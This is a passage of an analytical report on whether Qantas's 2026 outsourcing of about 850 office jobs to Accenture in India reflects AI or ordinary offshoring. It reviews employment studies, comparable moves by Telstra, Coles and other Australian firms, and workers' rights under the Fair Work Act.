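The economists then divided occupations into five groups by exposure and compared employment in each with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. By June 2026, total employment in the sample had grown by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group had grown by about 4%.

Workers aged 22 to 25 fared worse. Between 2022 and 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. The economists calculate that young people's employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers for every 100 in 2022, instead of 110). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

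Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young people in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, and the drop was no smaller than in the least exposed jobs. Mass replacement would have had the opposite effect. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one study that found suggestive evidence of higher layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

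Employment of young people fell most in occupations where workers hand tasks over to AI, and was flat or rising in those where workers mostly use AI for help. This is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason for a general hiring slowdown to affect the two groups of occupations differently.

Young people in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI did about 18 percentage points worse than those in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs halves the gap to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, a gap that chance could explain. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI was the reason, adjusting for graduate employment removes part of the effect being measured. The economists call the results descriptive in their summary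 of the study, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), and write that they can't yet say how much of the gap AI caused.

#### The same result in France

The Banque de France found much the same. *Generative AI* (October 2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that since the end of 2022 employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in occupations whose tasks generative AI could more easily perform or assist with. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Contract terminations also fell.

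The French economists also compared firms, which is more relevant to AI washing. Firms that reported using AI intensively did not have significantly more or fewer employees than other firms. If heavy users had been replacing many staff, they should have been shrinking relative to the others. This weakens any claim that adopting AI usually leads to big cuts within a few years. Some firms may still have made such cuts, since growth at firms that expanded thanks to AI could offset them. Firms that adopt AI early may also have been growing faster to begin with.

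Ireland's government similarly concluded, in a report quoted by Gizmodo, that changes linked to AI had come "mainly through changes in hiring and entry" rather than through employers dismissing existing staff.

#### Jobs that AI and offshoring both threaten

Jobs that are done on a screen and follow written rules are the easiest to send abroad and also the easiest to automate. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) used the Banque de France figures to report a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations, and observed that the more remotely a job can be done, the easier it is to automate. If thousands of companies moved accounts work to Bengaluru, a study of occupations exposed to AI could easily record the result as an effect of AI.

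Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the 18-point difference for young workers barely changed when they adjusted for whether a job can be done from home. Jobs that can be done from home are roughly the ones that can be moved overseas, so offshoring probably doesn't explain the gap. The age pattern also suggests this, because an employer that offshores an accounts department removes older clerks as well as younger ones, while in the American data only the young fall behind.

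### The Australian evidence

Sarah Hunter, an assistant governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, said in a speech in the week of the Qantas announcement that there was little evidence that AI had greatly affected total employment in advanced economies (reproduced in MacroBusiness, *Is the RBA worried about AI and jobs*, 2026). She said AI had not yet affected headcount at most of the companies the bank regularly interviews, and that those companies did not expect it to over the next year.

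She also described "tentative signs of adjustment". Employers were posting fewer job ads for exposed occupations, and employment was growing faster in less exposed ones, particularly for young people. But she called the differences modest and said it was too early to tell whether AI or something else had caused them.

The bank published a staff note, *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* (Major 2026), on 9 November. Major used 2025 scores from Jobs and Skills Australia, the government's adviser on the workforce, which rate occupations by how far AI could automate their tasks. Software developers and clerical and administrative workers were among the most exposed. Like the American economists, Major compared outcomes before and after November 2022 and found little evidence of material disruption, with some weaker outcomes among young people in exposed jobs. Major warns that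 a high score shows only what AI might do, not whether a firm has adopted AI or changed its hiring.

The same scores also can't be used to tell whether AI is more likely to replace workers or help them, because occupations with many tasks that AI could take over also tend to have many that it could assist with. Major cites research by the job-advertising company SEEK, which found that demand for workers was weaker in occupations open to automation and stronger in those where AI was more likely to help them.

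In July, the federal Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had published its *AI and employment in Australia report*, which tested whether job growth had shifted away from occupations exposed to AI after ChatGPT appeared. It found no broad upheaval, but exposed occupations had grown more slowly. According to Neely (2026), in *Australia's first government study of AI and jobs*, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 5.6% between November 2022 and February 2026, against 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. The department estimated that employment in exposed occupations was about 2% below its earlier trend, though the estimate varied with the method used.

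The department described this effect as "much smaller than public claims that AI is already producing large-scale job loss", in a passage quoted by CCIWA, a Western Australian business lobby. That seems right on the evidence to February. Since then, employers have had more economic reasons to cut jobs. Unemployment rose from 4.2% in February to 4.7%, a five-year high, and the Reserve Bank had raised interest rates five times in 2026 by the time Jose and Chen reported on the Qantas deal. A company might well cut staff because of these conditions and still mention AI when announcing the cuts.

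Australia should be a good place to see the effects of AI if they are large. The study *Kookaburras in the Coal Mine* notes, citing Anthropic, that Australians are among the heaviest users of AI per person. The country has also had little of the data-centre building boom that complicates the American figures. Low adoption is therefore a poor explanation for the small effects.

### Do the data contradict the employers?

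The employment figures don't refute companies' claims that AI led to their job cuts, though some writers treat them as if they do. In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) said in its headline that "the labor data isn't buying it".

Employers attributed 142,393 US job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, fewer than one in 1,000 of the country's roughly 160 million jobs. Even if all 214,218 cuts attributed to AI since 2023 had fallen on the fifth of jobs most exposed to it, they would amount to about 0.7% of that group. In the ADP sample, employment in that group grew about two percentage points more slowly than total employment. The payroll figures are therefore consistent with every employer that cited AI having told the truth.

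The data are good evidence against the claim that AI has already put millions of Americans out of work. But they don't show whether Procter & Gamble or Allstate described its own plans accurately, because they would look much the same if every employer had been lying.

Productivity figures have the same limit. Robson's *How to use the RBA's predictions to get ahead of the curve* reports that Hunter saw limited evidence so far that AI was raising productivity across the economy. She compared AI to electricity, whose biggest gains took decades. If companies everywhere were producing as much with far fewer people, productivity should have jumped, but a few hundred companies could do so without a noticeable effect on the national accounts.

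### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

The best-known incentive to overstate AI's role, described by Uri Gal, is that a cost cut looks better to investors when presented as an AI transformation. Companies that sell AI have another incentive, because saying that their own product has replaced staff also advertises it. Technology firms announced 178,450 of the cuts in Challenger's count for 2026, more than any other industry, though not all of them cited AI. Consultancies are in a similar position. PwC advises clients on using AI and can promote that service by saying it uses AI itself. According to Gizmodo, its global chairman said the firm had dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people because it now had AI.

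Managers can also have private reasons to attribute cuts to AI. An executive who has spent A$20 million on software, for example, needs to show savings. If the budget would have forced ten redundancies anyway, crediting them to the software makes the purchase look wise, and the executive may even believe the software made them possible.

Employers' incentives to play down AI's role in job cuts get less attention, but they can be just as strong. Workers and unions may resist, as the ASU did in February when it said that AI had replaced 30 head-office staff. The public, which airlines and banks have to sell to, may also be hostile. In a 2025 survey cited by the French Treasury, 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk.

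A company also needs its employees' help to automate their work. In the earlier example, only Helen knows that the airport manager forgets to update the blanket order. If she hears that software will replace her, she has little reason to tell anyone. Calling the project a "systems upgrade" may get better answers from her. A company that credits AI and then has to hire people back will also look foolish, whereas nobody can easily prove that a "restructure" has failed.

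Nobody knows which set of incentives is stronger overall, and it probably depends on the audience. A company can overstate AI's role to shareholders while understating it to staff. A claim deserves more weight when it is awkward for the company making it, such as when a company that doesn't sell AI tells a union that software has replaced its members.

Slower hiring is the easiest of AI's effects on jobs to hide. Neely describes it as a vacancy "that never opens", or a graduate intake a few places smaller. The employment studies suggest that AI has affected jobs mainly in this way so far. If so, much of its effect goes unannounced, while public statements about AI concentrate on layoffs, where there is less evidence that AI is the cause.

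### Applying the general evidence to one company

Even a reliable rate of AI washing would be weak evidence about Qantas, because the details of its case matter more than the average. If auditors found that 40% of the cuts employers blame on AI had another main cause, 40% would be a sensible starting estimate for a company about which nothing else was known. But Qantas has said that people in India will take over most of the transferred services before AI transforms them, and the rate among companies that say this is probably much higher.

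Payroll data up to mid-2026 show that where AI seems to have reduced employment, employers mostly did it by hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers largely kept their jobs. Qantas plans to remove existing positions, and nothing it has published suggests that it will spare experienced staff. The plan looks more like ordinary outsourcing than the typical effect of AI so far.

This should count only a little against Hudson's explanation. The American figures stop in June 2026, and the Australian government's stop in February. AI has improved a great deal since employers made many of the decisions behind those figures, and a plan that runs beyond 2027 depends on what the technology will be able to do then. An airline could be among the first to replace experienced clerks. This would appear late in national statistics, if at all, because 850 jobs are about one in 17,000 jobs in Australia.

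Accounts and procurement clerks work in occupations exposed to AI, but that does little to show whether AI caused the cuts. Their exposure makes it plausible that AI could take over their tasks, but an employer could just as plausibly move the work to clerks in Bengaluru.

A company can provide better evidence than any of these studies by being specific. Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast recommend that employers who cite AI name the work it changes, according to Human Resources Director. Qantas has named four departments, but following this advice for Helen's department would mean listing tasks, the software that will do each one, and a date.

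## How do the Qantas cuts compare with those of other Australian companies?

Several large Australian companies sent office work to India or elsewhere in Asia in 2026 and gave very different accounts of AI's role. Qantas emphasised AI. The telecommunications company Telstra said AI was not replacing anyone. The supermarket chain Coles mentioned AI to its staff but left it out of its public statement, and its rival Woolworths talked about foreign competitors. The plans were similar enough that what a company said is a poor guide to its reasons for moving the work.

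### Telstra's venture with Accenture

Telstra is the closest precedent because it also brought in Accenture to speed up its use of AI, and some of the work then went to India. In January 2025 Telstra announced a seven-year, A$700 million joint venture, owned 60% by Accenture and 40% by Telstra. The venture would modernise Telstra's data platforms and use "agentic AI" (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) to redesign how departments worked. Telstra kept control of the strategy and cut its data and AI suppliers from 18 to two.

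Telstra was moving data and AI specialists, rather than accounts clerks, into a joint venture with Accenture. It offered them jobs in the venture and said they would be offered a role at Telstra when the venture's seven years ended. The Communication Workers Union's *Telstra has announced a joint venture with Accenture* (2025) put the number of affected roles in Australia and India at 726. Telstra also said it expected the venture to become "more efficient and streamlined" over time, which staff could have read as a warning.

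On 10 February 2026, managers of the Telstra-Accenture data and AI joint venture proposed cutting 209 roles in Australia, less than a year after the venture began work. A spokesperson said this meant "reducing roles where work is no longer needed" and moving some work to the venture's team in India, according to iTnews' *Telstra-Accenture Data and AI joint venture to cut 209 positions*. The venture did not say how many of the 209 roles were no longer needed and how many would move to India. Qantas has not broken down its figure of 850 this way either.

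It's unclear whether the venture was cutting staff because it was going well or badly. A source told iTnews that it had fallen short on introducing AI for customers and making new data platforms match the old ones. The spokesperson denied this and said the venture had made "strong progress", including shutting down old platforms. Either account could explain the cuts, since a project needs fewer people after finishing part of its work, and a disappointing project has to save money.

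Telstra later confirmed that about 200 of the jobs had gone, according to Information Age's *Telstra International cutting jobs amid AI push*. Consultation with staff and unions had therefore hardly changed the total. Those affected were still looking for other positions at Telstra and Accenture at the time, and Telstra had found some openings at another Australian company.

For Qantas staff, the most worrying part is how quickly this happened. The 209 roles are 29% of the original 726, although that total included people in India. Anyone from Mascot who takes a job with Accenture in Australia has reason to ask how long Accenture will keep it there.

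The Telstra cuts also raise a question about Hudson's claim that Qantas couldn't hire data and AI specialists fast enough. Nine months before she said this, a venture majority-owned by Accenture was planning to make Australian data and AI staff redundant. Two hundred people wouldn't be enough to overhaul 1,000 applications, and some may have had the wrong skills or found other work by November. But a shortage of these specialists in Australia can't have been the only reason to use Accenture's teams in India.

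Telstra says the technology side has worked. Chief executive Vicki Brady said at the August results presentation that the company had shut down another 15 data platforms during the year, leaving 17, and was aiming for three (Telstra, 2026). She also said its AI capability was better than it would have been without Accenture, but was still in the second quartile of a global benchmark, below the venture's target of the top quartile. Brady signed the deal and has good reason to praise it, but outsiders can track the number of platforms from year to year. Qantas could publish a similar count for its 1,000 legacy applications.

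### The Infosys proposal

In the same week in February, Telstra proposed a separate set of cuts, partly through a deal with the Indian technology company Infosys. Most outlets used the figure of 442 roles but disagreed about what it meant. iTnews reported in *Telstra to outsource up to 442 tech roles to Infosys* that Telstra was set to "offshore" up to 442 roles.

The 442 figure was probably the net number of jobs that would disappear, not the number going to India. According to Information Age's *Telstra to axe 800 more jobs, move some roles to India*, Telstra planned to make 631 roles redundant in its enterprise division, which sells technology services to businesses and governments. Infosys would create 254 jobs, which were expected to stay in Australia and be open to Telstra staff, and Telstra would create ten. That leaves a net loss of 367, which matches the union's figure for enterprise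 and service delivery in CWU's *Telstra's Mass Offshoring Gamble* (2026). The remaining 75 presumably came from other parts of Telstra, such as its consumer division.

The union did not believe the Infosys jobs would stay in Australia for long. It said Infosys was setting up an Australian subsidiary to disguise offshoring, and the union's assistant secretary, James Perkins, told iTnews that Telstra was having the roles "offshored by stealth". He offered no evidence about Infosys's intentions, but the union's suspicion was reasonable because Accenture's venture had proposed moving work to India days earlier, ten months into a seven-year term.

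Telstra gave similar reasons for its cuts. A spokesperson blamed the "complexity of our legacy systems and processes" for slowing the company down, nine months before Hudson complained about Qantas's old software. However, Telstra did not present the cuts as a response to AI.

### "Replaced by AI"

Telstra and its AI joint venture both stressed that they were not proposing to replace any of these roles with AI, according to HRD's *Telstra flags hundreds of job cuts in fresh restructure*. The Age's *Telstra to Cut 209 Jobs from AI Joint Venture* (2026) reported more narrowly that the venture had no immediate plan to replace jobs with AI.

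The Telstra spokesperson who said AI wasn't replacing the roles also told Information Age that partners like Infosys would let the company "tap into their AI capabilities" and operate more efficiently. In May 2025, Brady had told investors that Telstra would probably have a smaller workforce by 2030, partly because of AI. The denial is consistent with both statements if people take over the work now and software takes over some of it later, which is also what Qantas says will happen.

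The CWU agreed with Telstra that AI wasn't behind the cuts. "This isn't about AI taking people's jobs," the union wrote, arguing that Telstra was replacing skilled Australians with cheaper workers overseas. Seven months earlier, it had accused Telstra of "using AI as its smokescreen" for 550 other cuts, according to Information Age's *Telstra says 550 new job cuts not a result of AI*. That accusation was odd, because Telstra had denied that AI was behind those cuts.

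Telstra's international arm proposed a five-year deal with Accenture that would remove 128 staff positions and 35 contractor positions, only eight of them understood to be in Australia, and create ten new ones. Information Age saw internal messages in which the division's chief executive, Roary Stasko, promised "re-engineered processes, automation, analytics and AI". He told staff that "this is not traditional outsourcing" and that doing the work internally "would take years". His argument is almost the same as Hudson's, but Telstra's spokesperson again said the company was not proposing to replace any roles with AI.

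The Accenture venture accounts for about 200 of Telstra's job cuts, a small share of the total. Telstra proposed 2,800 of its enterprise cuts in 2024, before the venture existed. It shed 1,200 roles in the year to June 2026, which Market Index's *Telstra rewards shareholders with $1bn buyback and bigger dividend despite revenue slip* (2026) attributed to the enterprise restructure, the sale of a business and cuts in the consumer division. Some accounts overstate the venture's role. When Qantas's talks became public in August, for example, Information Age wrote that the venture's rollout had "led to the axing of thousands of positions".

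### Did Coles blame cost or AI?

Coles, Australia's second-largest supermarket chain, gave its staff both reasons. On 7 August 2026 it confirmed it was expanding its partnership with Accenture to cover more finance, marketing, human resources and technology work. Black reported in *Supermarket giant raked over coals for shedding jobs* that "several hundreds" of office roles would be affected. The Australian Financial Review put the number at up to 1,000, with most of the work going to India.

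The clearest evidence of Coles's reasons is an email from its chief executive, Leah Weckert, who wrote that Accenture would help the company "modernise our technology and accelerate the use of AI". *Coles to shift head office roles to India under expanded Accenture agreement* (Jha, 2026) quotes the email, which the Review saw. Coles also told staff that the programme would support efficiency and cut costs, and said that "maintaining our cost leadership is critical".

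Press reports differ because Coles told the public less than it told its staff. In its statement in iTnews' *Coles' tech teams to be impacted as outsourcing to Accenture deepens*, Coles discussed skills, customers' expectations and, more briefly, lower costs, but did not mention AI. AAP's early report in The New Daily, *Coles to offshore hundreds of jobs in Accenture deal*, included neither cost nor AI among the company's reasons, so its readers would have thought the deal was entirely about digital skills.

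Later in the month Weckert gave another reason. Coles needed digital capabilities as good as Amazon's, she said, and "it's not easy to find the scale of capability here" (Enciso, in *Coles boss Leah Weckert says outsourcing jobs to India critical*). Hudson made the same argument about hiring, and it has the same weakness here, since building a better shopping app doesn't require moving the payroll department.

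Scott Cowen, whose union also represents Qantas's office staff, told Black that Accenture's one idea was to cut jobs in Australia, "do the same work for less somewhere else" and call it a partnership. Coles Group's *2026 Full Year Results Release* (2026) put underlying profit at A$1.26 billion, up 13.7%. That makes it hard to argue that Coles had no choice, but it is little evidence of AI's role either way, because profitable companies have reason both to adopt AI and to save money.

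#### What Coles expects to spend and save

Unlike Qantas, Coles has published the expected cost and benefits of its programme. It expects to spend about A$190 million on it in 2026–27, including redundancies, according to Inside FMCG's *Coles FY26 profit climbs as liquor falters and job cuts loom* (2026). Food & Drink Business reported that Coles expected the benefits to exceed A$100 million a year by the end of 2028–29.

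Coles's A$100 million in savings looks too large to come from wages alone. Spread over 1,000 roles, the highest number reported, it is A$100,000 a role, compared with the A$80,000 assumed in the earlier illustrative estimate for Qantas. If Coles moves only 500 roles, it would have to save A$200,000 on each, more than most office workers cost. Unless Coles plans to move more roles than reported, it probably also expects to save on software, suppliers or automation. This gives some support to Hudson's view that such deals involve more than cheap labour.

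The earlier estimate put Qantas's one-off costs for redundancies and the handover at about A$50 million. Coles expects to spend almost four times that, though some of the money will go on technology, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. If Qantas faced a similar bill and saved A$68 million a year, it would need almost three years to recover the money. In that case, moving the jobs would lose money if AI took over most of them within two years, so a company that expected such fast progress would do better to wait for the software.

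### Offshoring without AI, and AI without offshoring

Woolworths announced in June that it would outsource hundreds of finance, human resources and IT jobs to Asia. Qantas is moving largely the same functions. According to Newell's *Supermarket giant Coles follows Qantas with hundreds of jobs to move offshore*, Woolworths said it wanted to "remain competitive with the rapid expansion of international players". That explanation would have been just as plausible before ChatGPT was released.

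National Australia Bank, one of the country's four biggest banks, said in May that it would hire another 1,000 people at its offices in Vietnam and India. They would be its own employees rather than a contractor's, so this was offshoring without outsourcing. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) counted the bank among the companies that had expanded in Asia while shrinking at home and had not explicitly attributed the change to AI.

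According to Duneja, the Australian software companies WiseTech and Atlassian both cited AI as a factor in their job cuts in 2026. WiseTech makes software for freight companies, and Atlassian makes tools for office and programming teams. Atlassian cut 1,600 jobs, and its chief executive called the cuts "adaptation". The obvious objection to Qantas's explanation is that other people will be doing the same jobs. That objection doesn't apply in the same way to WiseTech and Atlassian, because neither presented its cuts as a transfer of work to a contractor like Accenture.

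The software companies could still be exaggerating AI's role in their cuts, because they gain from looking advanced. But programming is among the work that AI does best, so AI is at first glance a more plausible reason for their cuts than for moving procurement jobs to India.

Commonwealth Bank made the most specific claim about AI, and it turned out to be wrong. In 2025 the bank cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice system that it said had reduced the number of calls to staff. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime to cope. The bank reversed the cuts that August and admitted it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the roles.

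The bank may well have believed its own claim, and sincerely overestimating AI is a different failing from AI washing. The claim was relatively easy to test because the bank had named a tool, a team and an effect. If calls to the team did not fall, the explanation was wrong. Qantas has named no software, so nobody can test its explanation in this way.

The table compares the four cases involving a contractor with Commonwealth Bank's.

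| Case | Roles | Who takes over the work | What the company said about AI | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | 45 | An AI voice system | It had reduced calls to staff | The bank reversed the cuts |
| Telstra's venture, February 2026 | 209 | Partly the venture's own team in India, with Accenture's support | It was not replacing any roles | About 200 jobs went |
| Telstra and Infosys, February 2026 | 442 net | Partly Infosys, with 254 jobs planned in Australia | It was not replacing any roles | Telstra shed 1,200 roles in the year to June, some of them in this division |
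| Coles, August 2026 | Several hundred | Accenture, mostly in India | Accenture would speed up its use, according to the staff email | Coles budgeted A$190 million for 2026–27 |
| Qantas, November 2026 | About 850 | Accenture, mostly in India | Its pace was a reason for the deal, and it would transform the work later | Qantas promised consultation, with the first changes due by mid-2027 |

### How much a company's wording can tell us

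Telstra and Qantas could each have truthfully made the other's statement. Hudson could have said that Qantas was not proposing to replace any roles with AI, since Accenture's staff will take over the work. Brady could have said that the pace of AI required Telstra to change how it worked, since she had already told investors something similar. The statements differed because Telstra addressed who would do the work next, while Qantas addressed why it was reorganising. If Hudson had used Telstra's wording, the union would have had a harder time accusing Qantas of AI washing, even though the same jobs would still have gone to Accenture.

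A company's mention of AI is evidence that AI motivated its decision only if companies motivated by AI mention it more often than companies motivated by cost. Suppose half of all companies that offshore work because of AI say so, and half of those that do it only to save money also cite AI. Then we could learn nothing about a company's motive from its mention of AI. Nobody knows the real proportions, and a handful of Australian cases is too few to estimate them, but these cases do show that companies describe similar plans in whatever way suits them.

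A company's public statement doesn't prove whether AI caused its job cuts, whether or not it mentions AI, and this is a problem for the critics as well as the companies. Woolworths may have a detailed plan to automate its accounts department but have chosen to talk about competition because it thought shoppers would prefer that explanation. Coles seems to have made a similar choice, since it told its staff about AI on the same day that it gave the public a statement that didn't mention it.

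If a company moves work without announcing it, there is no wording to examine. At Telstra's August presentation, an ABC reporter asked Brady about an employee's allegation that the company had a "secret strategy" of replacing people who left its head office with staff in India. Brady said she was not aware of the allegation and that Telstra did not deliberately replace departing staff in this way, according to Telstra's published transcript.

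### Are they all preparing for the same automation?

A defender of Qantas could reply that the companies explain their cuts differently but are making them for the same reason. On this view, they all expect AI to take over much of their office work within a few years, so they are moving that work to contractors who can scale it back. The defender could add that Hudson was more open about this than the others.

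Wages have been lower in India than in Australia for decades, yet Telstra, National Australia Bank, Woolworths, Coles and Qantas all announced offshoring plans between February and November 2026. Something must have made offshoring more attractive to them at about the same time, and AI is a reasonable candidate. There is also some direct evidence. Telstra expects AI to help it manage with fewer people by 2030, Weckert mentioned AI in her email, and Coles Group had already given its office staff access to ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot.

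But these companies had more than AI in common in 2026. Interest rates were rising, and the supermarkets were worried about Amazon and other foreign competitors. Telstra, Coles and Qantas had all hired Accenture, which had the same service to sell each of them. Companies also copy one another. Once a telecommunications company and two supermarkets had moved their back offices to Asia, an airline's board would have found the idea less risky, and its managers would have had to explain why they weren't doing the same.

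National Australia Bank is the hardest case for this reply. If the bank wanted a workforce it could easily shrink, it would have little reason to put another 1,000 people on its own payroll, in any country. It may be hiring them for work it considers hard to automate, or to build the AI systems. Still, it seems to expect to need them for a while.

If all five companies are preparing for automation, that would explain why they want better data, standard procedures and flexible contracts, but not why they are moving the work out of Australia. Hudson's reference to AI would then seem more honest, but still incomplete.

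Telstra's venture should give the earliest indication of whether automation follows the move offshore. It proposed sending work to India more than a year before Qantas's first handover is due, and because it exists to build AI, it ought to be better than an accounts department at automating its own work. In the venture's first year, some of the work went to people in another country. If its Indian team shrinks over the next few years while doing the same amount of work, Qantas's promise will look more believable. If the team keeps growing, it will be fair to question whether Qantas will automate its invoice processing.

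## What can workers and the government do under Australian law?

Australian law allows Qantas to give its office work to Accenture, and Accenture to do that work in India. But Qantas has to consult the affected workers and their union, look for other work for them, and pay those it dismisses. If it doesn't, workers can take it to a tribunal, though they are more likely to win money than to get their jobs back. The government has promised new AI laws, but the ones it has described so far are for companies that build AI, and Qantas only buys it.

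### Consultation comes after the decision

The main statute is the Fair Work Act 2009, under which employers and unions negotiate enterprise agreements that set pay and conditions for a workplace. Section 205 requires every agreement to make the employer consult employees about major changes likely to affect them significantly. If an agreement lacks this requirement, a standard clause applies.

Under the standard clause, the duty begins once the employer has made a "definite decision". The employer must then tell employees what the change is, how it will probably affect them and what the employer will do to limit the harm. It must also give "prompt and genuine consideration" to their replies. It can withhold commercially sensitive information, which could easily include the price of a contract with Accenture.

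Qantas's office staff have their own agreement. The Fair Work Commission's *Australian Services Union (Qantas Airways Limited) Agreement 12* (2023) approved it for employees of Qantas Airways and its computing subsidiary, Qantas Information Technology. Clause 11 covers consultation, and clause 12 covers the introduction of change for one group of staff, the "airline officers". The agreement nominally expired seven weeks after the Commission approved it, but according to the website FairWorkMate, an agreement applies until it is replaced or terminated. Qantas and the union finished negotiating a new one in January 2026. The new agreement must also have a consultation clause, so staff have a right to consultation whichever agreement applies.

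The weakness of this right is that employers have to consult only after they have made a definite decision. An employer can therefore sign a contract first and talk to its staff afterwards, as Qantas did. The Australian Services Union (2024) raised the general problem in an earlier submission to the Commission, asking for industry-wide rules that would specify what employers must do to prevent job losses once they have decided on a major change.

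Consultation can still change a lot. Xinhua reported that Qantas had not yet settled individual outcomes, so the union can press for later dates, better payouts or more jobs in Sydney. It could also ask Qantas to cut vacant positions first. It is much less likely to persuade Qantas to cancel a contract it has already signed.

Employers that fail to consult workers can be taken to court. In one case, the Federal Court of Australia found that an employer had breached its agreement's consultation clauses by making significant workplace and roster changes without consulting. The agreement also required existing arrangements to stay in place while the two sides resolved a dispute, but the court did not find that the employer had breached that requirement. Such a clause can help a union more than a fine because it delays the change.

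Unions can also take disputes about an agreement to the Fair Work Commission. The Commission can help the sides negotiate and can impose an outcome if the agreement gives it that power. Even without a ruling, a dispute can force an employer to defend its reasons, as happened before Commonwealth Bank reversed its 45 job cuts.

As of early December 2026, there was no news of a result from the ASU's talks with Qantas, or of a Commission case about the 850 jobs. Either could have happened unreported, because consultation meetings are private and disputes often reach the Commission without publicity.

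#### Telling the union about larger redundancies

An employer that decides to dismiss 15 or more people for economic, technological, structural or similar reasons has separate duties under sections 530 and 531 of the Act. It must notify Services Australia, which pays unemployment benefits, and any union with members among those affected. The union's notice must include the reasons for the dismissals, the number and categories of employees, and when the dismissals will probably happen. The employer must also let the union discuss ways to avoid or reduce the dismissals.

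Qantas will almost certainly pass the threshold of 15. Once it decides on dismissals, it will have to give the union, in writing, some of the information missing from its announcement. It won't necessarily have to say how many jobs are going to India and how many to software, because the Act requires it to list categories of employees but not what replaces them.

The penalty for ignoring this duty is weak. The Commission can make orders that put workers in the position they would have been in if the employer had complied, but it can't use this part of the Act to reinstate anyone or award redundancy pay.

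### One employee, from announcement to dismissal

Suppose Helen, the invented accounts clerk, is 47, has worked for the airline for nine years and earns A$1,600 a week. In November 2026 she learns that finance will be among the first functions to move. In the new year, managers hold meetings about the change, and the union asks for the list of jobs. In March 2027 her manager tells her that her position will end on 30 April.

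Under the Act, Helen is entitled to five weeks' notice, four because she has worked there for more than five years and one because she is over 45. She is also entitled to redundancy pay, which rises from four weeks' pay after one year of service to 16 weeks after nine. It drops to 12 weeks after ten years, because long-serving employees usually have a separate right to long service leave. Helen is therefore due 16 weeks' pay, or A$25,600. If the airline had kept her until her tenth anniversary, the minimum would have been A$19,200.

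These are legal minimums, and large companies often pay more under their agreements. The earlier calculations assumed a payout of A$50,000 for Helen, about twice the minimum. An employer that finds her another acceptable job can ask the Commission to reduce the payment, even to zero.

If Helen thinks her dismissal was unfair, she has 21 days from the day it takes effect to apply to the Commission, so her deadline is 21 May. People who spend the first month looking for work can easily miss it. She qualifies because she has worked for the airline for more than six months and an enterprise agreement applies to her. Some of the 850 may be senior managers who can't apply because no award or agreement applies to them and they earn more than the pay threshold, which was A$183,100 in 2025–26.

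A conciliator then tries to settle the claim, usually by phone, and most claims end there. If this one doesn't, the airline will probably argue that Helen's dismissal was a genuine redundancy. As a legal article on the website Mondaq explains, a dismissal can't be unfair under the Act if it was one. Section 389 sets three conditions:

- The employer no longer needs anyone to do the person's job, because its operational requirements have changed.
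- It has met any duty to consult in the award or agreement.
- It would not have been reasonable to redeploy the person within its own business or that of an associated company.

Helen would probably lose on the first condition, even though Ravi in Bengaluru is doing her job. The Commission has generally read "anyone" as anyone in the employer's own workforce, so an employer that contracts the work out no longer needs an employee to do it. The result would be the same if a program had taken over her invoices, so whether the airline told the truth about AI doesn't matter for this part of the claim.

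She has a better chance with the other two conditions. The redundancy may not be genuine if the airline held one short meeting and ignored what the union said, or if its budget subsidiary hired an accounts clerk in April without considering her.

Helen would still have to show that the dismissal was harsh, unjust or unreasonable, and any compensation might be small. If the Commission thinks proper consultation would have kept her in the job for two more weeks, it may award her two weeks' pay (A$3,200). The maximum is 26 weeks' pay (A$41,600). The Commission could also order the airline to take her back, but that seems very unlikely once her whole department has gone.

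### Jobs that contractors are doing

In August 2025 the High Court, Australia's highest court, made the redeployment condition harder for employers to meet. In *Helensburgh Coal Pty Ltd v Bartley* (2025), a coal company had dismissed employees while contractors went on working in its business. The court held that the Commission could ask whether the company could have changed its operations to make positions available for those employees.

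The company said it had no vacancies to offer. But Graham recounts in *Digging Deeper into Redeployment* that the Commission found it would have been reasonable to give 22 of the dismissed workers the work that contractors were doing, so their dismissals were not genuine redundancies. The High Court unanimously rejected the company's appeal.

After this ruling, an employer can't just check its list of vacancies. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm that advises employers, told its clients to also consider making roles available. Kennedys' *High Court redundancy ruling allows FWC to question if all possible redeployment* gives similar advice and describes the inquiry the Commission can make as broad.

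The ASU probably could not use the Helensburgh case to make Qantas keep its accounts clerks and drop Accenture. The Commission still has to decide what was reasonable in all the circumstances, including the nature of the employer's business. Helensburgh's contractors were already working at its mine when it dismissed its own employees, who could do much of the same work, whereas Qantas is hiring Accenture as part of the change that ends the jobs. If the ruling required Qantas to move clerks back into the work it had just contracted out, hardly any outsourcing could produce a genuine redundancy, and the judges did not go that far.

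The case should help Helen more with work done by temporary staff. If Qantas has an agency worker covering for someone in treasury, or a consultant on a short contract in procurement, she can ask why she couldn't do that work after a few weeks' training. She can also ask about jobs at Jetstar, since associated companies count. Accenture's jobs in Australia would not count, because Accenture is not part of the Qantas group, although Qantas could negotiate places there for its staff.

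The ruling also gives some force to Qantas's promise to redeploy people "where possible", because ignoring a reasonable alternative job can make an otherwise lawful redundancy an unfair dismissal. Breaking a promise made in a press statement may, by itself, lead only to bad publicity.

### The ground staff Qantas outsourced in 2020

Qantas has already lost one large case about outsourcing. The courts ruled that the airline had failed to prove that it outsourced its baggage handling only for lawful reasons, but not that it had to keep its baggage handlers.

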